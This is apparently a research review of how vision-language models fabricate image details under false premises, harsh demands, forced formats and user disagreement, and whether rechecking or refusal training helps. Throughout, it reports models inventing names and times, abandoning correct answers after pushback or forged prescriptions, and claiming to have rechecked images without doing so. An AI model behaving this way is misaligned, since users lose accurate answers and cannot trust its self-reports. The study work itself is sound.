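| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

Every model did worse when the question assumed the missing object was present. Khayatan and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompt's assumptions cause more fabrication than poor vision or learned associations between objects. The drop probably exaggerates the effect of the assumption, because the yes-or-no questions are easier. A model can get about half of them right by guessing, but it has to volunteer a correction to reject the cap.

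The copying heads might also make the model mention an object that the prompt assumes is present, but neither study tested this. Both studies include Qwen2-VL-7B, so a direct test would be to remove its three copying heads and ask about the batter's cap. The stable POPE scores don't answer this question, because POPE never assumes that an object is present.

### Look-alikes and longer reasoning

Models are less likely to reject a prompt's false assumption that an object is present when the picture shows something similar. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used 258 photographs, each showing one object but not a particular look-alike, such as a newspaper but no magazine. They asked whether the look-alike was present and, separately, where it was, as in "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" For comparison, they asked the same kind of position question about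 an unrelated absent object.

On average, the ten models correctly denied that the look-alike was present 77.8% of the time. They rejected the position question 72.8% of the time for unrelated objects but only 43.5% for look-alikes. Similarity combined with a false assumption therefore caused many more errors than either did alone. The table shows the five models that the researchers also tested with step-by-step reasoning.

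| Model | Denies the look-alike | Rejects position question about the look-alike | Same question, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.8% | 74.8% | 36.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 82.6% | 68.6% | 52.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 79.5% | 45.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0% | 58.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.6% | 58.1% | 40.3% |

Reasoning made all five models worse at rejecting the false assumption. For the two Qwen3-VL models, the versions with and without reasoning were trained separately, so training may account for some of the difference. Raising the Seed models' reasoning effort from minimal to high brought no steady improvement.

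More than two-thirds of the errors made with reasoning occurred on photographs for which the same model had correctly denied the look-alike. The models could recognise that the object was absent but failed to do so, or to act on it, when the question assumed otherwise. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked where a licence plate was in relation to a street sign. It concluded in its written reasoning that there was no licence plate, but that it still had to answer. It then considered which nearby signs the user might mean and replied that the plate was to the right. A model can therefore state that the evidence is missing and still answer, though a single example can't show how common this is, and written reasoning may not reflect everything that produced the answer.

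The test has weaknesses. Some mistakes are mild, such as locating a newspaper correctly but calling it a magazine. The questions also offer two positions and no option to reject the premise. Qwen3.5-Plus picked the object pairs, which may have helped it come first without reasoning. However, human checkers confirmed that 113 of the 114 absent objects were missing from the images, and the model still came first when GPT-5.4 mini graded the replies. Seed-2.0-Lite fell from 68.6% to 54.3% under that grader because it often corrected the question and then gave a position anyway. A single score can't describe such replies well, since they are partly corrections and partly fabrications.

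### Attributes and printed text

Wording does not explain every false claim about an attribute. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the [object] [attribute]?" and attributes their false "yes" answers mainly to misleading signals from the image, not to expectations learned from language. Across 49 colour words, those more expected from language still tended to get more false "yes" answers (a correlation of 0.42), but for materials the correlation was only 0.03. The questions name an attribute without assuming that the object has it, so these findings don't contradict the purple-banana result.

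There is less evidence about text in images. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) runs a related test in which models transcribe unusual printed words in scenes that make the conventional spelling more likely. The misleading information comes from the scene, not the user. A closer counterpart to the waterlily test would show a sign that reads "OPEN" and ask what colour the word "CLOSED" is.

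## Does pressure from the user weaken the resistance?

A user can pressure a model without misdescribing the image, by demanding an answer in a harsh tone, allowing only certain forms of reply, or repeatedly disagreeing with a correct answer. These kinds of pressure test different things, although researchers often call failure under any of them sycophancy. Harsh demands and strict formats test whether a model will admit that evidence is missing, while disagreement usually tests whether it will stick to evidence that the image does contain.

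### Harsh demands for a missing detail

*Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies tone using Ghost-100, a set of generated images with 100 in each of six categories. Each image comes with five increasingly forceful prompts that ask for a detail it lacks, such as the name on an illegible badge or the time on an unreadable clock. Any specific name or time in the response is a fabrication.

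| Level | Prompt for a badge |
|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether the name is clearly visible, yes or no |
| 2 | Asks the model to please attempt to transcribe the name |
| 3 | Tells the model to transcribe the name accurately |
| 4 | States that the model is required to provide the name |
| 5 | Orders the model to give the name immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation" |

Human annotators judged whether replies from MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B contained an invented detail. Fabrication rose sharply from prompt level 1 to level 2 in all three models, then fell at level 3 in Qwen3-VL, at level 4 in Qwen2-VL and at level 5 in MiniCPM-V. The harshest prompt, level 5, therefore brought a drop only in MiniCPM-V, although the paper claims in its introduction that more demanding tones consistently lower the rate.

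The jump from level 1 to level 2 reflects a change in task as well as tone. The level 1 prompt asks whether the detail is visible, while the prompts at the other levels ask the model to supply it. He and Chen found a similar gap between judging whether a question has an answer and answering it. In one Ghost-100 example, a model answered "No" when asked if the time on a watch was clearly visible, but gave the time as 3:13 in response to the other four prompts.

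Hong and colleagues suggest that fabrication falls at higher levels because hostile wording triggers the refusals models learn in safety training. If so, the lower rate would not mean the model had checked the image more carefully. One badge example fits this explanation. The model read the illegible name as "NATL GEOGRAPHIC" at level 3 and "NATURAL" at level 4. At level 5 it declined on the grounds that disclosing the name might compromise privacy and security. The test counts that reply as a success, even though it implies there is a name to disclose.

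Another explanation for the same example is that models treat names as private whatever the tone. Times are not private, and in both of the paper's clock examples, models still gave a time at level 5. The researchers counted all refusals as non-fabrications and did not report the reasons for them. Sorting the refusals by reason, as Suresh and colleagues did, would show how much of the drop comes from safety training.

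### A larger test of tone

Three months later, most of the same researchers extended Ghost-100 to 800 images and nine open models in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026). They added scenes that suggest an object without showing it, such as a speaker at a podium with no microphone, where the model has to judge whether the object is present. The table shows the share of replies containing a fabrication for five of the models.

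| Model | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.6% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 37.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | About 14% | About 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The harshest prompt lowered fabrication most clearly in Gemma-4, whose rate peaked at 13.5% at level 3, then fell to about one reply in 800 at level 5. The rates for InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B also fell somewhat after a peak, but stronger prompts generally led to more fabrication. The rate for Qwen3-VL-8B, the only model in both studies, ended well above where it started. The later study did not include MiniCPM-V. Its results confirm that fabrication does not always rise steadily with pressure, but not that the harshest prompts usually reduce it.

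It doesn't settle the safety explanation either, because its severity scale gives every refusal the lowest score, whatever the reason. In one example, a model correctly reported no microphone at levels 1 and 2, claimed to find one at levels 3 and 4, and at level 5 again answered that none was visible. That last answer points to a different cause, because it is a correct denial based on the image, not a safety refusal. The level 5 prompt for these scenes also told the model to re-check the image, which may have helped it answer correctly.

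The prompts about objects vary in their instructions as well as their tone. At levels 4 and 5, they include an instruction to answer "PRESENT" if uncertain. A model that gives this answer may be following the instruction, so this is weak evidence that a harsh tone made it invent an object.

Results also varied by task. At every level, several models almost never claimed that an absent object was present, but they readily invented names and times. At level 5, most models gave a time for nearly every unreadable clock. Clocks make up 300 of the 800 images, so a model that invented a time for every clock and invented nothing else would have an overall rate of 37.5%, almost exactly Qwen3-VL's rate.

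The exact rates are unreliable. DeepSeek-VL's average is 61.8% in the text but 52.2% in the table. Gemma-4's listed average of 2.05% cannot be right, because its rates at levels 1, 3 and 5 alone would make the average at least 3%. For InternVL2.5, the rules that count fabrications and the model that scores their severity must give conflicting results on some replies. If 14% of its replies were fabrications, its average severity would be at least 1.28 on the five-point scale, but the highest reported average is 1.24. In an automated check, only 717 of the 800 images clearly met the design, but the main results include all 800.

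### When every permitted answer is wrong

Hong and colleagues say their level 4 prompts impose a rigid format, but the badge and clock prompts they print only demand an answer. OpenAI's missing-chart tests examine the effect of format more directly. In those tests, GPT-5.2 attempted more answers when the prompt fixed the output format. A multiple-choice question can apply similar pressure if none of its options is right.

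Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*, wrote multiple-choice questions with flawed options for 2,000 photographs. Some options give the wrong colour or position. Others give the right position, but the question adds a colour the object doesn't have. If a model chooses a flawed option, a second prompt repeats the question and asks whether it contains a mistake. A third adds an instruction not to be sycophantic, and a fourth adds "else" to the original options.

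Liu and colleagues call it Type II sycophancy when a model chooses a flawed option but reports a mistake under both the second and third prompts. They treat this as only weak evidence of sycophancy. Following the format explains it at least as well, because the model has to choose an option and none of them lets it reject the question. If the model reports no mistake under either prompt, they call the result authority bias, meaning that it trusts the user too much. But a model that failed to see the flaw would give the same replies.

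In most model families, total sycophancy rose with model size while authority bias fell. Larger models may therefore notice more of the mistakes without being more willing to reject the options. A group of 120 students spotted more of the traps than GPT-4o and showed less sycophancy by this definition, but more authority bias. Each student saw only three images and was told to answer by instinct.

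### Disagreement with a correct answer

*Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?* (2024) introduced MM-SY, the first benchmark that tests whether vision-language models give up correct answers when a user disagrees. The paper linked this behavior to too little attention to image tokens in the higher layers. Later work has also examined the reasoning that models write before they answer.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five commercial or recently released reasoning models on clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and photographs used to test for stereotypes. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure, then had the user assert a wrong answer, either in the same message as the question or as a follow-up to the model's correct answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the user's wrong answer, averaged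 over five ways of asserting it.

| Model | All tasks, same message | All tasks, follow-up | Pathology, same message | Pathology, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 43.4% | 44.0% | 60.7% | 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% | 72.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 17.0% | 23.6% | 25.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% | 80.3% | 85.8% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% | 74.3% | 26.5% |

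More forceful wording worked less often. When the assertion came with the question, the plain sentence "The answer is" followed by the wrong answer succeeded 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% for claiming to be an expert and 24.0% for claiming to be absolutely convinced. The plain sentence is not phrased as an opinion, so a model may treat it as information supplied with the question.

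Without pressure, the models answered only about 53% to 66% of the yes-or-no pathology questions correctly, not much better than chance. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 guessed at random whenever it didn't know, about 60% of its initially correct answers were lucky guesses, and giving those up is reasonable. But under pressure it gave up 95.5% of all its initially correct answers, so it must also have given up many for which it had some evidence.

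### Does the reported image change before the answer?

Islam and colleagues had language models judge where in its written reasoning a model first gave in to the user. Many of the user's wrong clock answers come from swapping the two hands. For example, at 2:15 the hour hand is just past 2 and the minute hand is at 3, so swapping them gives a wrong answer of 3:10.

If the model now describes the hour hand as pointing to 3, the judges record a change in its reading of the image. If it reconsiders because the user said 3:10, they record deference to the user's belief. It might also describe both hands correctly but work out the time incorrectly, or express new doubts that lead it towards 3:10. Or it might reason correctly to 2:15 and change only its final answer to 3:10.

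On the clock questions, 86% to 100% of the sycophantic reasoning first went wrong in the description of the image. On the stereotype questions, the reasoning mostly began by deferring to the user, and on pathology slides it was split between the two. Across all tasks, models reasoned soundly and then gave the user's answer in at most 0.5% of replies.

On clock questions, the model's description of the clock usually changes before its answer does. This does not show that its internal representation of the image changed first. The model writes its reasoning before its answer, so a model already likely to answer 3:10 could describe the hands to match. The labels are also uncertain, because agreement between the judges and individual human annotators on where the change began was only 0.28 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models also had fewer than 20 clock questions.

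The researchers tested whether the reasoning affects the answer, using questions on which a model had yielded to all five kinds of assertion. They kept the user's claim in the prompt but replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure. This corrected 79.2% of the answers on mathematical figures but only 31.4% on pathology slides. The restored reasoning probably led directly to the right answer, so the mathematical result may partly show that models repeat a conclusion they have been given. The pathology result is more surprising, because the models usually still gave the user's answer even after their own correct reading of the slide.

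### Repeated pushback and a forged prescription

Medical training does not appear to protect a model from pressure by the user. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) compared 16 models and found that the medical ones had high sycophancy and low accuracy. The benchmark includes only items on which pressure had already made a model change a correct answer, so results on its 4,995 items overstate how often models yield in general.

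*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) used 400 yes-or-no questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images without that selection. After a correct answer, a scripted user asserted the opposite for up to ten turns, and in some conversations also supplied an image of a fabricated prescription. Four open models abandoned 80.1% of their 6,488 correct answers. The rate ranged from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B, a medical model. Across this test and a second version with a different system prompt, 65.2% of the changes came at the first pushback and 99.7% within three turns.

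In one conversation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B both correctly answered that a CT scan showed two kidneys. The user then attached a prescription whose diagnosis was "No". Both models replied that the prescription did not change what the scan showed, but Qwen2.5-VL changed its answer to "No" in the same reply. Qwen3-VL kept the correct answer for all ten turns. This difference was typical. Among conversations where a model rejected the prescription while still giving the correct answer, Qwen2.5-VL later changed its answer in 77% and Qwen3-VL in 11%.

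These mismatches seem to conflict with the findings of Islam and colleagues, who almost never saw a model reason soundly and then give the user's answer. The order of the reply may explain the difference. The models in the medical test had to answer "Yes" or "No" before writing a sentence of reasoning, so the reasoning could not influence the answer. The medical test also used much smaller models.

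The prescription sometimes increased and sometimes reduced how often models abandoned correct answers. When the user simply insisted, Qwen2.5-VL abandoned 45.9% of its correct answers without the prescription and 89.6% with it. When the user cited specialists, Qwen3-VL abandoned 77.7% without it and 50.9% with it. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the prescription makes Qwen3-VL re-examine the image. They also tested questions that Qwen3-VL had first answered wrongly, with the user now supporting the wrong answer. The model switched to the correct answer on 47% of these without the prescription and 70% with it.

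But the prescription always carried the wrong answer, so a model that distrusted the document and chose the opposite answer would do better in both tests without looking at the scan again. Testing with a genuine report that gives the right answer would show whether the model was rechecking the scan or only rejecting the document.

A sentence in the system prompt can change how often models abandon correct answers under pressure. The sentence disclosed that all documents were synthetic and that no answer affected real care. In the test without a prescription where the user cited specialists, adding it lowered the share of correct answers that Qwen3-VL abandoned from 77.8% to 47.3%. In the test with the prescription and an insistent user, the share for Qwen2.5-VL rose from 89.4% to 99.6%. Either part of the sentence could have caused these changes.

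### Refusing a correct challenge

A model could pass all these tests by never changing its answer, but it would then ignore users who are right. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, found this problem when they trained models on misleading prompts paired with correct answers. The models gave in to misleading users less often, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections. The researchers attribute this to the models learning a shortcut of keeping their first answer whatever the user says.

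Their tests of untrained models show why both kinds of challenge matter. The user tells the model "I don't think that's right" after either a correct or a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. Scores are in benchmark points, and the highest in the comparison is 795. When the user challenged correct answers, LLaVA-NeXT-8B scored 595 and InternVL2-8B scored 313. But when the user challenged wrong answers, LLaVA-NeXT-8B scored 497 and InternVL2-8B scored 605. LLaVA-NeXT-8B did better on correct answers partly because it was less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. A model that uses the image should change wrong answers much more often than right ones.

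Pi and colleagues also replaced each image with a written description that contained the correct answer. Averaged over their tests, user opinions changed GPT-4o's answers 12.4% of the time with images and 7.5% with descriptions. Models gave way more often when the images had lower resolution. Pi and colleagues conclude that models are less confident about images than text. The comparison favours text, since the description states the answer while the model has to work it out from the picture. InternVL2-8B did worse with text than with images when the user challenged its correct answers, scoring 128 instead of 313. It scored 795 when the user challenged its wrong answers, so it seems to have changed its answer almost every time.

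Giving more weight to the user can be sensible when the picture is hard to read. Pi and colleagues trained a model to describe the image, consider whether the user's challenge is misleading or corrective, and then answer. They report that this reduced sycophancy without making the model too stubborn. Islam and colleagues did not test correct challenges, so Grok's low rate of 10.8% after a follow-up could reflect either better use of the image or a general tendency to keep its earlier answer.

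## Does looking at the image again help?

Pi and colleagues trained their model to describe the image before responding to a user's challenge. A model can also check a draft in a second call, return to the image partway through its reasoning, or use a tool to enlarge part of it. In each case it may write something like "I checked, and she is wearing a dress." The model could write that sentence even if the image had no effect on it, so testing for an effect requires changing what the model can see or read.

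### A false sentence beside the picture

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tests how models describe and verify images accompanied by a misleading sentence, such as a wrong caption. It used 499 generated pictures of odd scenes and 499 ordinary photographs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question for each image, along with a true, a false and an irrelevant sentence. For the odd pictures, the false sentence describes the scene people would expect. In one example, the picture shows salt used as the coffee sweetener, the false sentence mentions sugar, and GPT-5.1 answered "sugar".

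Their main procedure calls the model twice. In the first call, the model gets the image and the question but not the sentence, and it describes what is visible and rates its confidence. In the second, it gets the question, the sentence and the description, and is instructed to trust a confident description over the text. A control version includes the sentence in the first call too. The table gives accuracy on the odd pictures, with the false sentence present in every column but the first.

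| Model | No text | Image and text together | Two calls, text shown in both | Two calls, text hidden from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

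When GPT-5.1 received the image and text together, 92.0% of its answers matched the false sentence. The other models' rates ranged from 14.2% to 54.3%. The two-call procedure cut GPT-5.1's rate to 8.4%.

These figures overstate the influence of the text, because many of the questions ask what is usual. One asks what food people usually heat in a microwave, and the only answer scored as correct is "ice cream", because that is what the picture shows. "Leftovers" would also be a reasonable answer. A model that ignored the sentence and answered from general knowledge would also be counted as following it. Even when the sentence correctly described the odd scene, GPT-5.1 scored only 17.8%.

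The fall from 26.3% to 7.9% is better evidence that the false sentence misled GPT-5.1. The other five models scored higher with the false sentence than with no text. That may be because the prompt with text also included an instruction to prioritise the image if the two conflicted, which was a hint that the question was about this picture.

### Describing first and verifying a draft

Lai and Huang also tried simpler procedures with GPT-5.1 on the same odd pictures and false sentences.

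| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image and text together | 7.9% |
| Describe the image, then answer in a second call | 11.8% |
| Describe the image, then answer in the same call | 24.5% |
| Draft an answer, then verify it against the image in a second call | 43.9% |
| Ignore the text if it conflicts with the image | 57.3% |
| List the evidence from image and text separately, then answer | 73.5% |

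Describing the image helped little by itself. In the version that scored 11.8%, the prompt for the second call had the model use its "best judgment" if the description and the text conflicted. The prompt in the main procedure instead had it answer about this particular image, not what is typical. With that instruction, GPT-5.1 scored 63.7% even when the false sentence was visible in both calls, so much of the improvement came from telling the model how to use its description.

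Verifying a draft did worse than a single call with a firm instruction to ignore conflicting text. The verification prompt and the evidence-listing prompt also asked for an answer about "the specific image", which removes the ambiguity in the questions. Some of their gains over the basic prompt may come from that wording rather than from looking at the image again.

The effect of hiding the text from the first call is easier to interpret. Hiding it raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 20.5 points and that of four other models by 3.5 to 8.2 points, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's by 5.2 points. This suggests that when GPT-5.1 can read the false sentence, it often includes the false claim in its description. The evidence is indirect because the scores are for final answers rather than descriptions. The control prompt also encouraged the model to use the text to identify objects.

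A description can also go wrong without any misleading text. When asked about an object that an ancient warrior would carry, Kimi-K2.5 described the electric guitar in the picture, then added the typical spears, swords and shields. It was not given the false sentence about a shield and spear, so these additions came from what it had learned. Its final answer was still the guitar.

The two-call procedure can lower some models' accuracy when the text is harmless. With an irrelevant sentence beside the odd pictures, accuracy fell by 11.2 points for Qwen3-VL Instruct and 4.1 for Kimi-K2.5, while the other four models gained 13.6 to 49.5 points. Qwen3-VL Instruct sometimes lost details it had got right in a single call, with its answer changing from a cricket to a "grasshopper or katydid", or from a screwdriver to "no tool visible". When Lai and Huang pooled odd and ordinary pictures with all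 three kinds of sentence, Qwen3-VL Instruct's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 69.6%, while GPT-5.1's rose from 36.8% to 80.0%. The procedure also took about 1.5 times as long.

The benefit depends on who wrote the text. On 100 unusual pictures with text rewritten by GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with a single call and 85.0% with the two-call procedure. The other three models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL Instruct and Kimi-K2.5, scored higher with a single call.

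### Does the model use the image less as it reasons?

Many studies measure how much a model attends to the image tokens as it generates words. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025), for example, found that reasoning models attend less to the image as their reasoning grows longer. But a model may depend on the image even when its attention to it is low, so removing the image partway through generation is a stronger test of dependence.

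In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested QVQ-72B, an early open reasoning model, on mathematical questions it could not answer from text alone. They kept the first part of its reasoning, removed the image and let it finish. Removing the image halfway through lowered the score from 43.1 to 40.9, while removing it early lowered it by about 20 points.

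*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) tested the same idea on eight open models of 2 to 38 billion parameters. On WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.3% normally, 64.6% when the image was removed after 50 generated tokens, and 71.7% when it was removed after 200. The image mattered for longer when Qwen3-VL-32B was tested on LogicVista, a test of visual logic. It scored 51.6% normally, 27.9% with removal after 50 tokens, and 46.0% with removal after 200.

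Some of the losses at 200 tokens are small because the averages include answers that had already ended, which removing the image could not affect. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and false assumptions, InternVL3.5-8B scored the same with or without removing the image at 200 tokens, but the reported share of the prompt removed was 0%, so almost every answer had probably finished by then.

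Even a real decline in dependence doesn't show that the model has lost information from the image, because its earlier text may already contain what it needs. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-32B and simple generated scenes. The model first received the correct answer to a question about which quarter of the picture contained a certain object. It then had to count the objects of one colour in that quarter. The earlier answer did not mention colours, so the model still had to get them from the image.

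The researchers blocked attention to the image at two stages of the reasoning. Accuracy fell when they blocked it before the model wrote the colours, but they observed no effect once the model had written enough of them to give the count. They also replaced the stored image states with those from a picture in which they had recoloured objects to change the count. This moved the model's answers towards the other picture's count only if they did so before the model wrote the colours.

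Later reasoning can therefore rely less on the image and more on the model's own description, which works well if the description is right. But if the model has written that the woman is wearing a dress, later steps may build on the error even though the overalls are still available in the image tokens. The experiment does not prove that writing the colours caused the change, since the later stage also came after more processing. The stage-by-stage results also cover only one model and artificial scenes.

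Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, stopped three reasoning models at different points and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first, but on two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it later fell by more than two points from its peak. In Vision-R1, one of the three models, 55% of errors involved misreading the image. The model had answered many of these questions correctly when stopped earlier, though testing many stopping points also gives it more chances to be right by luck.

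### Does "let me check the image again" bring a new look?

If a model re-examines the image, it should notice when the image has changed. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, built 800 pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers, mostly about mathematics and technical subjects. After a model had reasoned about one image, the researchers added a phrase such as "Wait, let me check the image again", swapped in the other image, and let the model continue. They counted the answer as correct only if it fitted the new image.

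The table shows four of the 15 open models they tested, including versions trained to reason at length ("Thinking"). In the last column, the user asked the model in a new turn to re-examine the image.

| Model | New image from the start | Swapped after the model's phrase | Swapped before the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
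| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The larger Thinking model could answer most questions about the new image, and did when a user asked it to look again, but it usually did not after a phrase about looking again in its own reasoning. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of the old reasoning. It was similar or lower when they swapped the image at points where the models had written such a phrase themselves, so adding the phrase did not cause the errors.

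An image does not normally change halfway through an answer, so it makes some sense for a model to rely on its earlier reasoning. The test is also hard, because the model has to reject a detailed account that was correct a moment before. But if looking at the image again can't overturn a detailed account that doesn't match it, it would also fail to correct a detailed misreading.

In the middle layers that Shi and colleagues report for the two Thinking models, attention to the image rose by 48% to 97% after the phrase, although they describe the phrase as bringing a negligible change. After the user's request, attention more than doubled in every layer reported. Part of either rise could be a reaction to the new image, since the swap happened at the same moment.

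Doubling the attention weights on the image tokens after the phrase raised Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, still well below the 76.0% it achieved without the old reasoning. Too little attention therefore explains part of the failure.

Tian and colleagues had obtained better results by inserting phrases such as "I need to see the image" at four points in the reasoning. Attention to the image rose sharply in the example they plotted, and the phrases reduced the later loss of accuracy. Supplying the image again at those points worked better, finishing about 1.5 points above ordinary reasoning. The two studies don't directly contradict each other. A phrase may make a model use the image enough to help with an ordinary question, but not enough to overturn a complete line of reasoning about a different picture.

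### Cropping and enlarging

Some systems let the model request a closer view. *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* (2026) proposes a method in which the model drafts an answer and identifies what it is unsure of. A separate tool then marks the relevant regions on the image, and the model revises its answer using the marked copy. This leaves a record of what the model received, which a written claim to have checked the image does not.

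A model's request for a crop of the image does not show that it used the crop. According to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), recent studies attribute most of the gains from training models to use image tools such as cropping to better underlying ability, not to the images the tools return. A model can therefore improve after this training and request sensible crops even if the crops contribute little to its answers.

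Judging whether a particular crop helped is also difficult. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), human annotators and Gemini 3 Pro saw the correct answer and the model's response when judging this, so a crop could have looked useful just because the response was right. The instructions in *$R^2$* (2026) are stricter. They omit the correct answer, and a crop counts as necessary only if it makes clear a relevant detail that was hard to make out before. Replacing the crop with one from another part of the image would test its effect directly.

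Enlarging an image can recover small details lost in the model's first view, but not a name that the camera never captured clearly. If a badge is illegible in the original image, the model should still decline to read it after a closer look.

### What a claim to have checked is worth

A model's claim to have checked the image is weak evidence that its answer is right, partly because models make such claims so often. Shi and colleagues found reflective wording such as "wait" in 93% and 97% of the reasoning traces from the two Qwen3-VL Thinking models, so a reader can't use it to tell which answers the model has checked.

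More checking also doesn't reliably lead a model to decline to answer. When important visual information was missing, the reasoning models tested in *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) wrote more about rechecking the image and their own logic, but they still showed little ability to abstain. The extra reflection suggests that the missing information affected their reasoning.

The swap experiments cover only open models, because the researchers could not replace the image partway through a closed model's reasoning. The experiments also used only questions that could be answered from either image. A closer test for fabrication would swap in an image that lacks the needed detail and check whether the model declines to answer after writing that it will look again. For someone using a closed model, a new request to re-examine the image, or a separate call that omits the first answer, gives better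 evidence than the model's claim to have looked again.

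## Can instructions, training or steering make models decline for the right reason?

Rechecking an image rarely makes a model decline, but researchers can also try to produce refusals directly by instructing the model to decline, training it to, or steering its hidden states towards refusal. Suresh and colleagues compared these three methods on the same 900 MoHoBench questions, using InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Every question is unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

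### Instructions to refuse

They wrote three instructions about when to refuse, each of which also asked for an explanation. The evidence instruction told the model to refuse if the image provided too little evidence or the answer was uncertain. The general instruction told it to refuse any request that "should not be answered", without saying which requests qualified. The safety instruction told it to refuse to help with anything harmful and to answer benign requests normally. All the questions were benign, so the safety instruction gave the model no reason to refuse.

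The table shows the share of questions each model refused, with the instruction placed before and then after the question.

| Model | No instruction | Evidence | General | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9%, 33.3% | 55.3%, 47.0% | 27.1%, 24.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4%, 57.3% | 57.4%, 45.0% | 32.9%, 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0%, 79.9% | 56.2%, 62.0% | 33.1%, 32.3% |

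The evidence and general instructions raised refusal by 18.4 to 45.2 percentage points, while the safety instruction changed it by −2.3 to +13.2. Suresh and colleagues conclude that an instruction's meaning matters, not just the presence of extra text. But the comparison doesn't show that the models respond to the mention of evidence. The general instruction mentions neither evidence nor the image, yet it worked better than the evidence instruction in the smallest model. The safety instruction also tells the model to answer benign questions, which could explain its weak effect.

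The best position for an instruction depends on the model. Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it lowered the refusal rate by about 8 points in both InternVL models and raised it by 14.9 points in Qwen. More individual replies changed than these totals suggest, as moving an instruction changed whether the model answered or refused on 13.7% to 23.6% of questions. Adding the safety instruction before the question lowered Qwen's refusal rate by only 1.6 points, but 6.3% of its replies changed from an answer to a refusal and 7.9% changed the other way. The image and the question stayed the same, so many refusals depend on the wording around the question as well as on what the image lacks.

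Much of the increase also came from questions that a model could reject without seeing the picture. Qwen refused 407 more questions when the evidence instruction followed the question than when there was no instruction. About 189 of those were subjective or philosophical, and its refusal rate on such questions rose from 6.2% to 68.2%.

### Training on refusals

Suresh and colleagues also trained each model on 10,000 examples with four methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce a target reply. DPO and SimPO use pairs of replies and make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. ORPO combines the two approaches. The table shows the share of questions the models refused when given no added instruction and, in brackets, the share of all replies that contained both refusal language and an attempt to answer.

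| Model | Untrained | Supervised | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% (1.8%) | 87.7% (27.9%) | 83.9% (33.2%) | 40.4% (2.1%) | 20.0% (2.8%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% (1.6%) | 90.3% (17.1%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 31.1% (1.0%) | 27.7% (1.7%) |
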